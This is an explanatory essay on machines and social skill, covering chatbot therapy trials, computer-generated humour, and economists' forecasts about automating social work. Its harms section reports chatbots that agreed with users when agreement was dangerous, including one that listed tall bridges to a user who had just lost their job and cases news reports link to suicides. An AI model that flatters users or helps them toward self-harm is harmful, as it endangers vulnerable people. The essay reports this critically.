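*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) used expert ratings to compare machines with therapists. Each of 227 people had a live, typed therapy session with an ordinary LLM, the same LLM with an added program that guides its clinical reasoning, or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT skill, without knowing who had conducted which session.

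The guided LLMs scored higher than the therapists on every dimension, including empathy, and 43% higher on average than the unguided LLMs. Nearly three quarters of the guided LLMs' sessions outscored the top tenth of human sessions. But participants' own ratings of the guided LLMs and the therapists were statistically indistinguishable.

Limbic, a British company that sells mental health AI, built the added program and ran the study. Rollwage works there, and the last author, Ross Harper, is its chief executive. The blind rating protects against some bias, but the company still chose the task, and typed sessions left the therapists without voice or facial expression. The clinicians also judged technique rather than results. In Limbic's data from 8,920 users of its app, 52% of those with the most exposure to the guided system recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. However, nobody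 assigned users to more or less exposure, and those already improving may have been more willing to work through a full session.

Other researchers are less positive about chatbots' technique. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots managed basic therapeutic conversation but applied specific treatment methods inconsistently. Weizenbaum had expected a machine to have technique but lack the human part. If this study is right, an unaided chatbot is better at sounding like a therapist than at applying treatment methods.

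### Harms and legal limits

Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people who were given the chatbot. According to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, Kai's users had a human support team on call day and night, and the program alerted the team to signs of acute risk. The Kai trial reported no serious harm, but it had excluded anyone who was actively suicidal or had a severe mental disorder. These results support the use of supervised chatbots, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a desperate person uses a general-purpose one at home.

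The record there is worse. Quartz (2026) describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and the chatbot gave them a list. ELIZA could not have made that mistake because it had no information about bridges. Jutla's team reported in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026 that ChatGPT was 26 times more likely to give a less appropriate answer when a message showed signs of psychosis. News reports have also linked several suicides to chatbots that agreed with whatever a user said. Such reports cannot establish how often this happens or what the person would otherwise have done, but they describe chatbots agreeing with users when agreement is dangerous, which good therapists are trained to avoid.

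Developers can reduce these risks. Mill Brown, chief medical officer of the mental health company Spring Health, told The Washington Times that his company had shown that added safety software can detect suicidal intent and respond responsibly. But a long conversation is harder to make safe than a single answer, and the review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports substantial gaps in the safety and consistency of leading LLMs when a case requires follow-up over several exchanges. Users in the Kai trial also became less inclined to seek ordinary therapy, which saves money if they are well but could delay treatment for those who later get worse.

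In 2025 the American Psychological Association asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate chatbots marketed as therapists. That August, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Nevada prohibited companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care, and Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

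### What is left of Weizenbaum's position

The factual objection is false as Weizenbaum stated it. He made shared experience a condition of the "very possibility" of help, but people with mild or moderate symptoms have improved more with a chatbot than without one. Even hand-written programs like Woebot, which nobody thinks can feel anything, have done some good. His objection would fail even if the empathy came from the experts whose dialogues went into Therabot or the staff who monitored it. The experts had never met the patients, and staff stepped in only occasionally, so neither group could have shared most patients' experience in the way he required.

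A narrower version of the objection is still open. MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* argues that symptom scores miss much of what people want from therapy, such as getting to the root of their problems, understanding themselves and improving their relationships. Trials of eight or twelve weeks are too short to detect those changes. Kai's failure to reduce post-traumatic stress does little to support the idea that some patients need a person, because the psychologists' groups did no better and Kai was not designed to treat trauma. A fair test would compare a chatbot with individual therapy over a year.

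Brooks's remark also holds if "psychiatrist" has its ordinary meaning, a doctor who diagnoses, prescribes and takes responsibility for difficult cases. But even here the gap between computers and humans has narrowed. In one structured test, an LLM with access to clinical guidelines chose the next treatment for bipolar depression about as well as experts and made fewer poor choices than community clinicians, although the test was far simpler than running a clinic.

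The trial results don't affect Weizenbaum's moral objection. The Illinois law comes close to enacting that objection, since it makes no exception for chatbots that perform well. But most people who now want a human in charge, including Shoshani and the Therabot team, cite safety, a reason that will weaken if chatbots become safer. Weizenbaum's objection doesn't depend on safety, so anyone who wants to keep it needs to explain what patients lose by being helped by a machine, even when the help works.

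## Jokes and humour

Turing listed a sense of humour among the things people thought a machine would never have. The researchers who tried to write joking programs made a more careful claim. Ritchie (2009), in *Can Computers Create Humor?*, traces it to the computer scientist Oliviero Stock, who in 1996 called fully developed humour processing "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could achieve it without solving the central problems of artificial intelligence. On this view, machines may well be funny one day, but not fully so until they can do more or less everything else that minds do.

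A one-sentence joke can draw on shared knowledge, timing and a model of the listener, none of which is in the dictionary entries for its words. In an example from *Frame-Shifting Humor in Simulation-Based Language Understanding* (Bergen and Coulson, 2006), somebody says that people had so much fun diving from a tree into the swimming pool that "we decided to put in a little water". To get the joke, a listener has to know that pools normally contain water and what happens to someone who dives into an empty one. To make it, the speaker has to know that the listener will take the water for granted, and has to keep the word "water" until the end because the surprise depends on it.

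In an essay printed with Bergen and Coulson's, Stock and his colleague Carlo Strapparava repeated that humour was AI-complete, because good jokes require "a subtle understanding of situations". In another, Anton Nijholt wrote that general humour understanding would have to wait "until we've solved all AI problems". Kim Binsted, who introduced the essays, wrote that many people believed computers would never use or appreciate humour, and added that people had once thought the same about chess.

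Journalists and comedians repeated the claim that computers cannot joke. New Statesman (2015) called joking "one more thing a human can do that a computer can't", though it added "at least for now". In WHYY's *No AI in humor*, Allison Bishop, a computer scientist and stand-up comedian, said her parents were happy when her brother became a comedy writer because no machine would replace him.

### How JAPE wrote a riddle

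Early joke programs avoided the difficulty by sticking to jokes that need hardly any knowledge. Binsted and Ritchie's 1994 paper *An implemented model of punning riddles* described JAPE, a program that wrote riddles like those in children's joke books. It had a dictionary, a list of words that sound alike or have two meanings, six rules for how the words in a pun must be related, and some sentence templates. It could produce a riddle as follows.

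1. It takes an ordinary noun phrase from the dictionary, such as "woolly jumper", which in Britain means a sweater.
2. It looks up "jumper" in its list and finds another meaning, something that jumps.
3. It looks for a thing that fits each half of the phrase. A sheep is woolly, and a kangaroo jumps.
4. It puts both into a template and gets "What do you get when you cross a sheep and a kangaroo?" The answer is the phrase it started from.
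5. It checks that the question doesn't give away the answer by using the same word, and that the nonsense meaning isn't a real phrase already.

With another template, the same pun becomes "What do you call a sheep that can leap?"

Volunteers who knew nothing about JAPE, a program that generates riddles, wrote its dictionary entries so that nobody could slip jokes into them. Fourteen judges then scored 188 of its riddles from 0 to 5. The average was 1.5, and Binsted and Ritchie called the results "jokes, but pathetic ones". The better riddles included "What do you call a murderer that has fibre?" (a cereal killer). A riddle about what kind of device has wings, with the answer "An aeroplane hanger", scored half a point. The judges had no human-written riddles for comparison, but *Computers Learning Humor Is No Joke* (Winters, 2021) reports that children in a later test found JAPE's most comprehensible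 riddles about as funny as published ones. The claim that a computer could not make up a joke that amused anyone was therefore already false by the late 1990s.

The method did not lead much further. JAPE could find puns by using a list of words that sound alike, but no list records what people take for granted about swimming pools. Its rules covered only about a quarter of the punning riddles in one joke book. It also took no input, so it couldn't joke about something a person had just said. Each new type of joke needed a new set of rules. Stock and Strapparava, for example, wrote a separate program for silly acronyms, which turned MIT into "Mythical Institute of Theology". By 2009 Ritchie himself thought that yet another pun generator would hardly count as progress.

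In 2013 Saša Petrović and David Matthews replaced some of the hand-written knowledge with statistics from a large body of text. Their program filled in a single template to produce lines such as "I like my coffee like I like my war: cold". People found its jokes funny 16% of the time, compared with 33% for human jokes of the same form.

### Frey and Osborne's recipe

Also in 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne discussed jokes in *The Future of Employment*, their forecast of which jobs computers might take over. They wrote that to make a subtle joke, a program would need a database holding "a richness of knowledge comparable to that of humans" and some way of benchmarking the program's subtlety. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they wrote, "We now have both", but they described the first requirement as "a large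 database of human-generated jokes".

The two versions are quite different. A publisher could sell a large database of jokes, but knowledge as rich as a human being's is close to what Stock meant by AI-complete. The 2013 version also describes LLMs better. Jokes are a small part of the text that LLMs learn from. LLMs can joke about airports or tax returns mainly because they have learned from so much ordinary writing on those subjects.

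Developers supplied the second ingredient, benchmarking, in a way that Frey and Osborne had not expected. In 2013 they thought the main obstacle to creative machines was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" for someone to put them into a program. Unless this problem could be avoided, they expected highly creative jobs to be safe for decades. Developers avoided it by tuning LLMs on raters' preferences, so nobody had to say what makes a joke subtle. But this is a rough benchmark for humour, since most of the answers that raters compare are not jokes.

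### Writing jokes

*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) concludes that LLMs can easily produce passable jokes, but that choosing the good ones is harder. It was written by the team that came first in English and Chinese at SemEval's *MWAHAHA*, a joke-writing contest for computer programs. The team had LLMs write varied jokes for each prompt, then used a model of audience preferences to pick one. The remaining difficulty is therefore predicting what listeners will find funny. Anyone on the internet could judge the contest, but it compared programs with one another, not with comedians, so winning it doesn't show how funny a program is by human standards.

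The entries vary a lot. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) prints the jokes that three LLMs wrote from the same instructions. Given a headline about the European Union botching its regulation of AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the robot uprising was on hold because "the killbots have to click Accept All Cookies before firing". This is a decent joke that relies on readers associating cookie banners with EU regulation. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had to use the words "hammer" and "laptop", wrote about someone who prepares for a "clean install" with soap and a towel. It then ruined whatever humour there was by explaining that the phrase "means software, not washing".

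Several studies have compared machines with human joke-writers.

| Year | Machine | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A headline writer based on BERT, an early language model | The Onion, an American satirical newspaper | 9% of headlines funny, against 38% |
| 2024 | ChatGPT | Ordinary people | Nearly 70% of raters found ChatGPT funnier, and about 25% found people funnier |
| 2024 | ChatGPT | The Onion | About equally funny |
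| 2025 | GPT-4o | People making internet memes | Funnier on average, but the top-rated memes were human |
| 2025 | Several LLMs | Human answers in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game | Below middling human answers |

The two rows about The Onion show how quickly machines improved, although the studies used different measures. The 2020 program, which Winters describes, had one success, a published headline about the United States asking pugs if they can do anything. Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz ran both of the 2024 comparisons. USC Today reports that raters in the first comparison did not know who had written which joke, and that the result was similar across demographic groups. In the second, ChatGPT wrote new headlines in The Onion's style, and *AI outshines humans in humor* (Dolan, 2024) reports that it did about as well as the professionals. Headlines are among the shortest forms of comedy,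 so this does not show that ChatGPT could have written a good sketch.

Professionals who tried LLMs as writing tools were less impressed. Piotr Mirowski and colleagues ran workshops with comedians in a 2024 study, which *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites as evidence that LLM output is often "generic or bland". This is compatible with the ratings, because a writer who is always at least mildly amusing will beat most amateurs on average, but a comedian needs a few much better jokes. The meme study described in Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* found the same pattern.

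LLMs did worst at Oogiri, a comedy game in which players give funny answers to a set prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) sorted human answers into high, middle and low tiers, and people rated the LLMs' answers below the middle tier. People playing a comedy game may well give funnier answers than members of the public whom a researcher asks for a joke, which would explain why LLMs beat people in one study and lost in the other. The models in all of these comparisons are now out of date.

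### Judging and explaining jokes

Some models can now predict which cartoon captions readers will prefer more accurately than most people can. A team at Koç University in Istanbul worked with Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of The New Yorker, to train models on how professional caption writers think. The best model picked readers' preferred caption 76.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people without special expertise, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026).

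Jack Hessel and colleagues (2023) used The New Yorker's caption contest to compare AI models with people on three tasks: matching a caption to its cartoon, identifying the winning caption and explaining the joke. People did better at all three. On matching, the best AI scored 62% and humans scored 94%, according to Neuroscience News' *Can Robots Crack a Joke?* People also preferred the explanations written by humans.

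Zhou and colleagues then narrowed the gap in ranking captions by giving the model better descriptions of the cartoons, adding LLM-written reasoning about why each caption might be funny, and tuning the model on people's preferences. It reached 82.4% accuracy, which they describe as expert level. The Koç team's model scored lower, but on a different test, so it is not necessarily worse. Both tests involved choosing between captions. Researchers have studied joke explanation less, and neither score shows whether people would still prefer a human's explanation.

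General-purpose models without this special training were much poorer judges in 2025. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* had three of them score Oogiri answers and compared their scores with people's. Agreement in ranking was between 0.17 and 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The models scored answers unrelated to the prompt too highly and rated LLM answers at least as highly as the best human ones, which would make a model bad at editing its own jokes.

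But people don't agree much about jokes either. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared pairs of jokes and all agreed on only 31.7% of them. In the JAPE study, one judge gave nine riddles full marks, and the other judge who saw them gave each two points or fewer. A judge can at best predict what an audience will like on average, which is what the Koç and New Yorker tests measure. They don't measure the different skill of predicting what will make one particular friend laugh.

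### What became of "AI-complete"

Stock's reasoning has held up better than the forecasts people based on it. He expected good jokes to require broad knowledge of the world, and machines did become much funnier after learning from a huge range of human writing. JAPE's shortcut worked only for puns, which early LLMs were weak at. Winters explains that these models received text in chunks that hid the individual letters, which made wordplay difficult.

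In 2021 Winters wrote that "for the foreseeable future, humans will likely still have the last laugh". If that meant writing short jokes better than the average person, the forecast held for about three years. In March 2023 the psychologist Roddy Cowie, in *Computational research and the case for taking humor seriously*, called Stock "well vindicated" for stating in 2002 that deep modelling of humour was "not something for the near future". One reason he gave was that learning programs need examples that people have labelled with their reactions, and he found it hard to imagine how anyone could label all the humour in everyday life. LLMs had already avoided most of that work, because they learn mainly by predicting unlabelled text.

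Cowie has a better case if "modelling" means explaining. Ritchie argued that a program containing a mysterious box that creates humour would teach us nothing about how humour works, because we would then have to explain the box. An LLM is such a box, since it can be funny without giving anyone the theory of humour that many of these researchers wanted.

Cowie also distinguished telling jokes from everyday humour, such as defusing a tense conversation with a light remark. Researchers have only begun to measure everyday humour. Toplyn and Amir (2026) introduced a benchmark of 80 short conversational texts rated for funniness by experts, because no existing test scored funniness in conversation on a numerical scale.

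### A bet on knowing when to laugh

On 30 December 2024, the scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about generative AI, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel acceptable to both will decide.

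The first task is to watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the plot twists and "know when to laugh". The AI must also summarise the film without spoilers or made-up details and answer questions about the characters and their motives. Other tasks range from learning a new video game to writing Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.

The bet is still open in December 2026. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that estimate covers all ten tasks. Brundage needs only eight of them, so he could win even if no AI ever laughed at the right moment.

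The film task is a better test of humour than most of the claims in this debate because it concerns something people can observe. Researchers have already used audience laughter in recordings of TED talks to locate the punchlines. The judges could similarly ask the AI to mark the funny moments in a film and compare them with the moments when a cinema audience laughed, though an AI could pass this test without being amused by anything.

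### Is it only recombination?

Frey and Osborne were not persuaded in 2023 that ChatGPT understood humour. They discussed a scene it had written for the sitcom Seinfeld, in which Jerry has to learn a sorting algorithm. The script contains a reasonable joke but also calls for audience laughter when Elaine orders a chicken salad. Frey and Osborne concluded that ChatGPT had picked up what a sitcom script sounds like and that it "simply recombines existing human writing".

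The laughter at the salad is a real fault, and two years later the Oogiri judges showed a similar one by favouring irrelevant answers. Both are cases of bad judgment, and the New Yorker studies suggest that training can improve it. The complaint about recombination is weaker, because in 2013 Frey and Osborne had themselves described one kind of creativity as "making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas". Ritchie drew a more useful distinction, writing that a program that repackages the jokes it was given is of little interest, but one that learns from existing jokes and produces noticeably different ones would be "a significant achievement". He also pointed out that much human humour stays within established forms.

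LLMs both recycle old jokes and write new ones. When Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting (2023) had ChatGPT produce 1,008 jokes, more than 90% of them were the same 25 jokes, which supports the sceptics. But asking for "a joke" with no topic invites the most familiar ones. SemEval set constraints to push programs "beyond memorization", and few stored jokes will fit both a recent headline and the instructions. The joke about the killbots and their cookies is not one of the 25, though nobody can prove that it had never appeared before.

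An online forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, says that at the end of 2027 AI "still can't tell novel funny jokes". If "novel" means that nobody has told the joke before, machines could already make up novel riddles in the 1990s and can now make up novel topical jokes. If it means inventing a new kind of comedy, very few people have done that, and there is no good evidence that an LLM has.

"Sense of humour" can also mean being amused, and ratings of jokes can't show whether a machine is amused. Comedians use their own amusement to decide which lines to drop, and a sceptic could fairly say that LLMs that overrate weak jokes lack this filter. But the winning MWAHAHA team filtered out bad jokes with a model that predicts what audiences prefer, which works whether or not the model finds anything funny.

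## Labour forecasts that treated social skill as safe

Economists came to the subject of social skill by asking what work computers would leave for people. Several influential forecasts between 2003 and 2017 named work that involves understanding, persuading or looking after others. Each forecast combines a claim about what machines can do with a claim about employment, and either can be right when the other is wrong.

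### Rules that nobody can write down

Most of the forecasts rest on an argument that Autor, Levy and Murnane made in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove whatever pattern was punched onto its cards. Modern computers were vastly faster, they argued, but still did only what their stored instructions specified. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Bookkeeping and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line are both routine in this sense.

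The economists argued that many everyday tasks are not routine because the people who do them can't state the rules they follow, which means a programmer can't write those rules down for a computer to carry out. They quoted Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell". They counted "complex communications" among these tasks and noted that very few computer programs could "form persuasive arguments".

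Shannon had said much the same about the brain in 1961. The economists added a model of what it would mean for jobs. With their symbols simplified, a country's output is

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *N*ᵝ,

where *R* is routine work by people, *C* is work by computers, *N* is non-routine work by people, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because *C* is added to *R*, a computer can take the place of a routine worker. But *N* is multiplied by the rest, so more computing makes each hour of non-routine work more productive. If β is one half and firms double the total of *R* and *C*, an extra hour of non-routine work yields about 41% more than before.

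American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model well. From the 1970s, people spent less of their working time on routine tasks and more on analysis and on dealing with others, mostly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. The same industries had hardly shifted in the 1960s, before computers had spread. Autor and colleagues estimated that the change in tasks could account for 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

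They were careful about the future, writing that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers and that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". In a footnote they mentioned neural networks, but only to say that these had played little part in the computer revolution so far. LLMs, which would later undo the argument, are neural networks.

### Complex communication

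Two of the three economists, Levy and Murnane, soon made a bolder claim in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They divided the work that computers were making more valuable into "expert thinking" and "complex communication". They defined complex communication as "conveying not just information but a particular interpretation of information", as people do when they persuade or explain. They accepted that computer scientists would keep expanding what computers can do, but expected the boundary between human and machine work to keep moving "in the same direction", with people doing more expert thinking and complex communication.

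That is a forecast, whereas "not yet" described only the present. *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*, an MIT News article from January 2005, drops the qualification entirely. It attributes to Levy the view that resourcefulness in non-routine tasks is "an irreplaceably human way of being smart", although the wording may be the reporter's.

A story in the book's first chapter is evidence against treating social skill as safe. In June 2003 a General Electric technician arrived to fix an ice-maker and apologised for having had to phone for directions. Speech recognition software had taken the customer's call, though the technician blamed a call centre that had just moved from India to Costa Rica. The software had read out menus, recognised the customer's choices and booked the visit, but it could not recognise a street address. In 1990 an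 operator in the United States would have done the job.

The software could not hold a conversation, but it didn't need to, because the company had replaced the conversation with a menu. The 2003 paper makes the same point about cash machines, which took over much of a bank teller's work without making small talk. So a job can disappear even if no machine acquires the social skill that people brought to it. A forecast that a job is safe because machines can't chat also needs evidence that customers will insist on talking to a person.

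Levy and Murnane credited Herbert Simon with the most foresight. In 1960 he had predicted that a larger fraction of workers would have jobs in which face-to-face service was important, though he was "far less confident" about which occupations these would be.

### How social intelligence became a bottleneck

By 2013 the argument from rules needed revision. Autor and colleagues had given driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of tasks that computers could not do. Ten years later, *The Future of Employment* said that engineers understood both problems well enough to automate them. Frey and Osborne attributed this change to programs that could find patterns in large collections of data, so nobody had to write the rules. They kept the earlier equation but moved most non-routine work into the part where computers replace people.

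Frey and Osborne identified three "engineering bottlenecks", abilities that they expected to stay hard to automate and therefore to protect the jobs that need them: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They included social intelligence because computers had trouble recognising natural emotion in real time and more trouble responding to it. Even in typed conversation, they noted, no program had convinced the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that began in 1990, that it was human. They blamed a lack of common sense, which people find "difficult to articulate" but would have to provide to the program.

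In giving that reason, Frey and Osborne returned to the argument from rules, just after explaining why it no longer held for driving. A program that can learn to drive from records of how people drive might also learn common sense from records of what people write, as LLMs later roughly did. The only solution Frey and Osborne discussed was to scan and copy an entire human brain, which they thought unlikely within a decade or two.

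They turned these judgments into numbers as follows.

1. They took ratings of occupations from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains, and chose nine that matched the bottlenecks. The four for social intelligence were social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose the occupations they were most sure about.
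3. They trained a classifier on the 70 examples. It combines an occupation's nine ratings into a score, *f*, and converts the score into a probability of automation, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶠ). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.
4. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It forecast that jobs requiring a lot of social intelligence were unlikely to be automated "over the next decade or two", a period ending between 2023 and 2033.

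Frey and Osborne assumed that social skill protects jobs when they chose the ratings and labelled 70 jobs, so their 702 probabilities are not evidence that it does. The classifier only extended their opinion of those jobs to the other 632, and it contained no information about whether a computer could negotiate. They acknowledged that the O*NET data were not collected to measure how easily a machine could do a job. The ratings record how much of a skill a human worker needs, and a skill that is demanding for people may be easy for a machine, or the other way round.

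Some of the results now look odd. Frey and Osborne illustrated the idea with a curve that put dishwashers at high risk of automation and public relations specialists at low risk, because dishwashing takes so little social intelligence. LLMs have since started writing press releases, and restaurants still employ dishwashers. Frey and Osborne's estimates also put telemarketers among the jobs at highest risk, although telemarketing is mostly persuading strangers.

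### Deming's premise and his findings

The Harvard economist David Deming wrote that "computers are still very poor at simulating human interaction" in a paper that circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2017. The Journalist's Resource's *Social skills are increasingly valuable in the jobs market* quotes the sentence and gives his reason, that interaction requires theory of mind. The claim was fair in 2015, and the word "still" limited it to that time. Summaries of the paper were less guarded. NBER's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2015) placed such interaction "at the heart of the human advantage over machines".

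Deming studied human workers and found that jobs requiring strong social skills grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all American jobs between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Wages rose by about 26% in jobs that required both kinds of skill and by about 6% in jobs that required only the mathematics. People with better social skills also earned more than others of similar cognitive ability.

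He explained the wage findings with a model of teamwork. Colleagues are good at different things, so they gain by swapping tasks. For example, one might edit a memo while another does the expense report. Swapping takes coordination, which social skill makes easier. This mechanism would also work in an office with no computers, and later chatbots do not change what employers paid in 2012.

Deming's premise about machines matters only for explaining why social jobs multiplied and predicting whether they will keep multiplying. Even the past growth has other possible explanations. Harvard Gazette's *Golden age for team players* lists nursing, teaching, therapy, medicine and law among the occupations that grew fastest as a share of the workforce, and an ageing population needs more nurses and doctors however good computers are at conversation.

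### McKinsey's dates

McKinsey's forecasts are the easiest to check because they have dates. *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), a set of McKinsey slides, divides about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, each requiring some of 18 capabilities. Three of the capabilities are social and emotional. "Sensing" means identifying someone's social and emotional state, "reasoning" means working out how to respond to it, and "output" means displaying a suitable emotion in return. The slides give psychiatrists and legislators as examples of workers with the least automatable jobs.

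McKinsey's analysts rated people ahead of machines on nine of the 18 capabilities, including all three social and emotional ones, according to Business Insider's *Humans are still better than robots at these 9 professional skills*. They didn't consider the gap permanent. McKinsey Global Institute's *Harnessing automation for a future that works* listed "sensing emotion" alongside driving among the things machines were increasingly able to do. McKinsey forecast when technology would reach the level of the median human worker, and revised those forecasts in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

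| Capability | Date given in 2017 | Date given in 2023 | Brought forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | 2027 at the earliest | 2023 | 4 years |
| Social and emotional sensing | About 2037 | About 2030 | 7 years |
| Social and emotional output | About 2048 | About 2031 | 17 years |
| Social and emotional reasoning | About 2050 | About 2033 | 17 years |

McKinsey's revised date for language was the year it published the revision, so it was acknowledging something that had already happened more than forecasting. The dates for the top quarter of human performance moved even further. Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, writing in Deseret News, read McKinsey's chart as moving social and emotional reasoning and sensing 20 to 25 years earlier at that level.

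As computers improved at language, estimates of their potential to automate whole kinds of work also changed. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* puts the potential for automating the management and development of talent, which depends heavily on dealing with people, at 49% in 2023, up from 16% in 2017. These percentages refer to what existing technology could in principle take over, and McKinsey expected adoption to take decades.

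A revision shows only that the experts changed their minds, so the dates also need checking against what machines have done. By 2025, LLMs were outscoring people on written tests of emotional intelligence. If those tests measure social and emotional reasoning fairly, McKinsey's 2017 date was about 25 years too late, and its revised date was about eight years too late. But McKinsey was forecasting performance at work, where a manager has to notice that someone in a meeting has gone quiet. The revised dates for that kind of work are still in the future. The 2017 dates can be considered wrong for written material, and McKinsey has abandoned them for live interaction.

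McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) still holds that work drawing heavily on social and emotional skills "remains largely beyond the reach of automation". Its examples are a teacher who reads a student's expression and a salesperson who senses that a client is losing interest. It estimates that desk work, teaching and other non-physical activities protected by these skills take up roughly a fifth of all American working hours. It also says that AI systems "would need to interpret intention and emotion" before automation could go much further. That is reasonable for a classroom but too sweeping for text, where LLMs already interpret intention and emotion well enough to outscore most people.

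Their overall estimate is also a reason for caution about all these percentages. It is that existing technology could automate 57% of American working hours, whereas the 2023 estimate was 60 to 70% of employees' time. The two are not strictly comparable, because the newer figure covers only the United States and comes from the more cautious of two scenarios (the other gives 65%). Still, models improved a great deal between the two estimates, so the figure ought to have risen. The fact that it did not suggests that much depends on what the analysts count as automatable.

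### Frey and Osborne look back

In 2023 Frey and Osborne revisited their old forecasts and wrote that they had "firmly believed" creative and social tasks would remain "safe havens" for human workers unless technology made major leaps. They had based the social part of this belief on how slowly chatbots were improving. Nearly half a century after the chatbot ELIZA, the best-known success was Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a boy from Odessa with poor English and convinced 29% of judges in a 2012 contest that it was human. Frey and Osborne thought this showed the weakness of the test rather than progress in AI.

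Frey and Osborne were right about the chatbot Eugene Goostman. But they inferred what machines could do from the machines people had already seen, an induction Turing had described in 1950. Goostman was a poor guide to programs that learn from data, and their own paper had argued that such programs were about to transform other kinds of work.

The phrase about major leaps also makes the old forecast sound more conditional than it was. In 2013 they attached a similar condition to creative jobs, which they expected to be safe "in the absence of engineering solutions", but their passage on social intelligence gave an estimate of a decade or two with no such condition. A forecast that makes an exception for major leaps is also hard to score, because any invention that proves it wrong can be counted as a major leap.

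Their new rule was that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". Walmart, for instance, was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear, and now considered work safer if it was done in person or relied on long-standing relationships.

This was a large concession, but Frey and Osborne followed it with a forecast much like their old one. They suspected that LLMs were already near their limit, because developers had used up much of the available text, training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and tuning on human ratings seemed to have stopped helping. They therefore expected the bottlenecks of 2013 to keep limiting automation "for the foreseeable future". As in 2013, they had mistaken the limits of current methods for limits of the technology itself.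 Developers have since built far better models, including the ones that passed Jones and Bergen's three-player Turing test.

### Have the jobs followed the forecasts?

These forecasts held up until 2012. The share of jobs requiring social skill grew, as Simon had predicted in 1960, and Levy and Murnane's advice to invest in communication would have served a student well in 2004.

More recent evidence is patchier but mostly points the same way. Yee and colleagues report that American employers' demand for teaching and nursing skills is rising, while job advertisements mention routine writing and research less often. New jobs are appearing in healthcare and personal services, and hiring has reportedly slowed for entry-level programmers and analysts. Frey and Osborne considered software engineers safe in 2013, so this evidence suggests that creative intelligence has begun to offer workers less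 protection before social intelligence has.

Nurses lift and wash patients as well as reassure them, so employment figures can't show whether social skill or physical work protects their jobs. In the jobs that Yee and colleagues consider hardest to automate, about half the working hours go on physical activity that no current machine can do. Telephone sales and customer service would be a better test, because they are social but not physical. If Frey and Osborne's 2023 rule is right, those jobs should shrink first.

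Employment in a job can also grow after machines have learned its central skill. Radiologists are the usual example. AI has become good at their main task, reading images, yet the number of American radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic has enlarged its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while introducing hundreds of AI models. Yee and colleagues say that the software freed doctors for complex decisions and patient care. The same could happen with conversation, so a growing number of therapists would not show that chatbots are bad at therapy.

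The number of jobs may not be the first thing to change. Suppose computers begin to do some of the non-routine work in the equation of Autor and colleagues, and call their contribution *D*. An extra hour of human non-routine work is then worth

β × ((*R* + *C*)/(*N* + *D*))¹⁻ᵝ.

More computing of the old kind, *C*, still raises this value, but more of the new kind, *D*, lowers it. The model that explained why communication became more valuable after 1970 therefore also implies that communication can lose value once the premise about machines no longer holds, even if everyone keeps their job.

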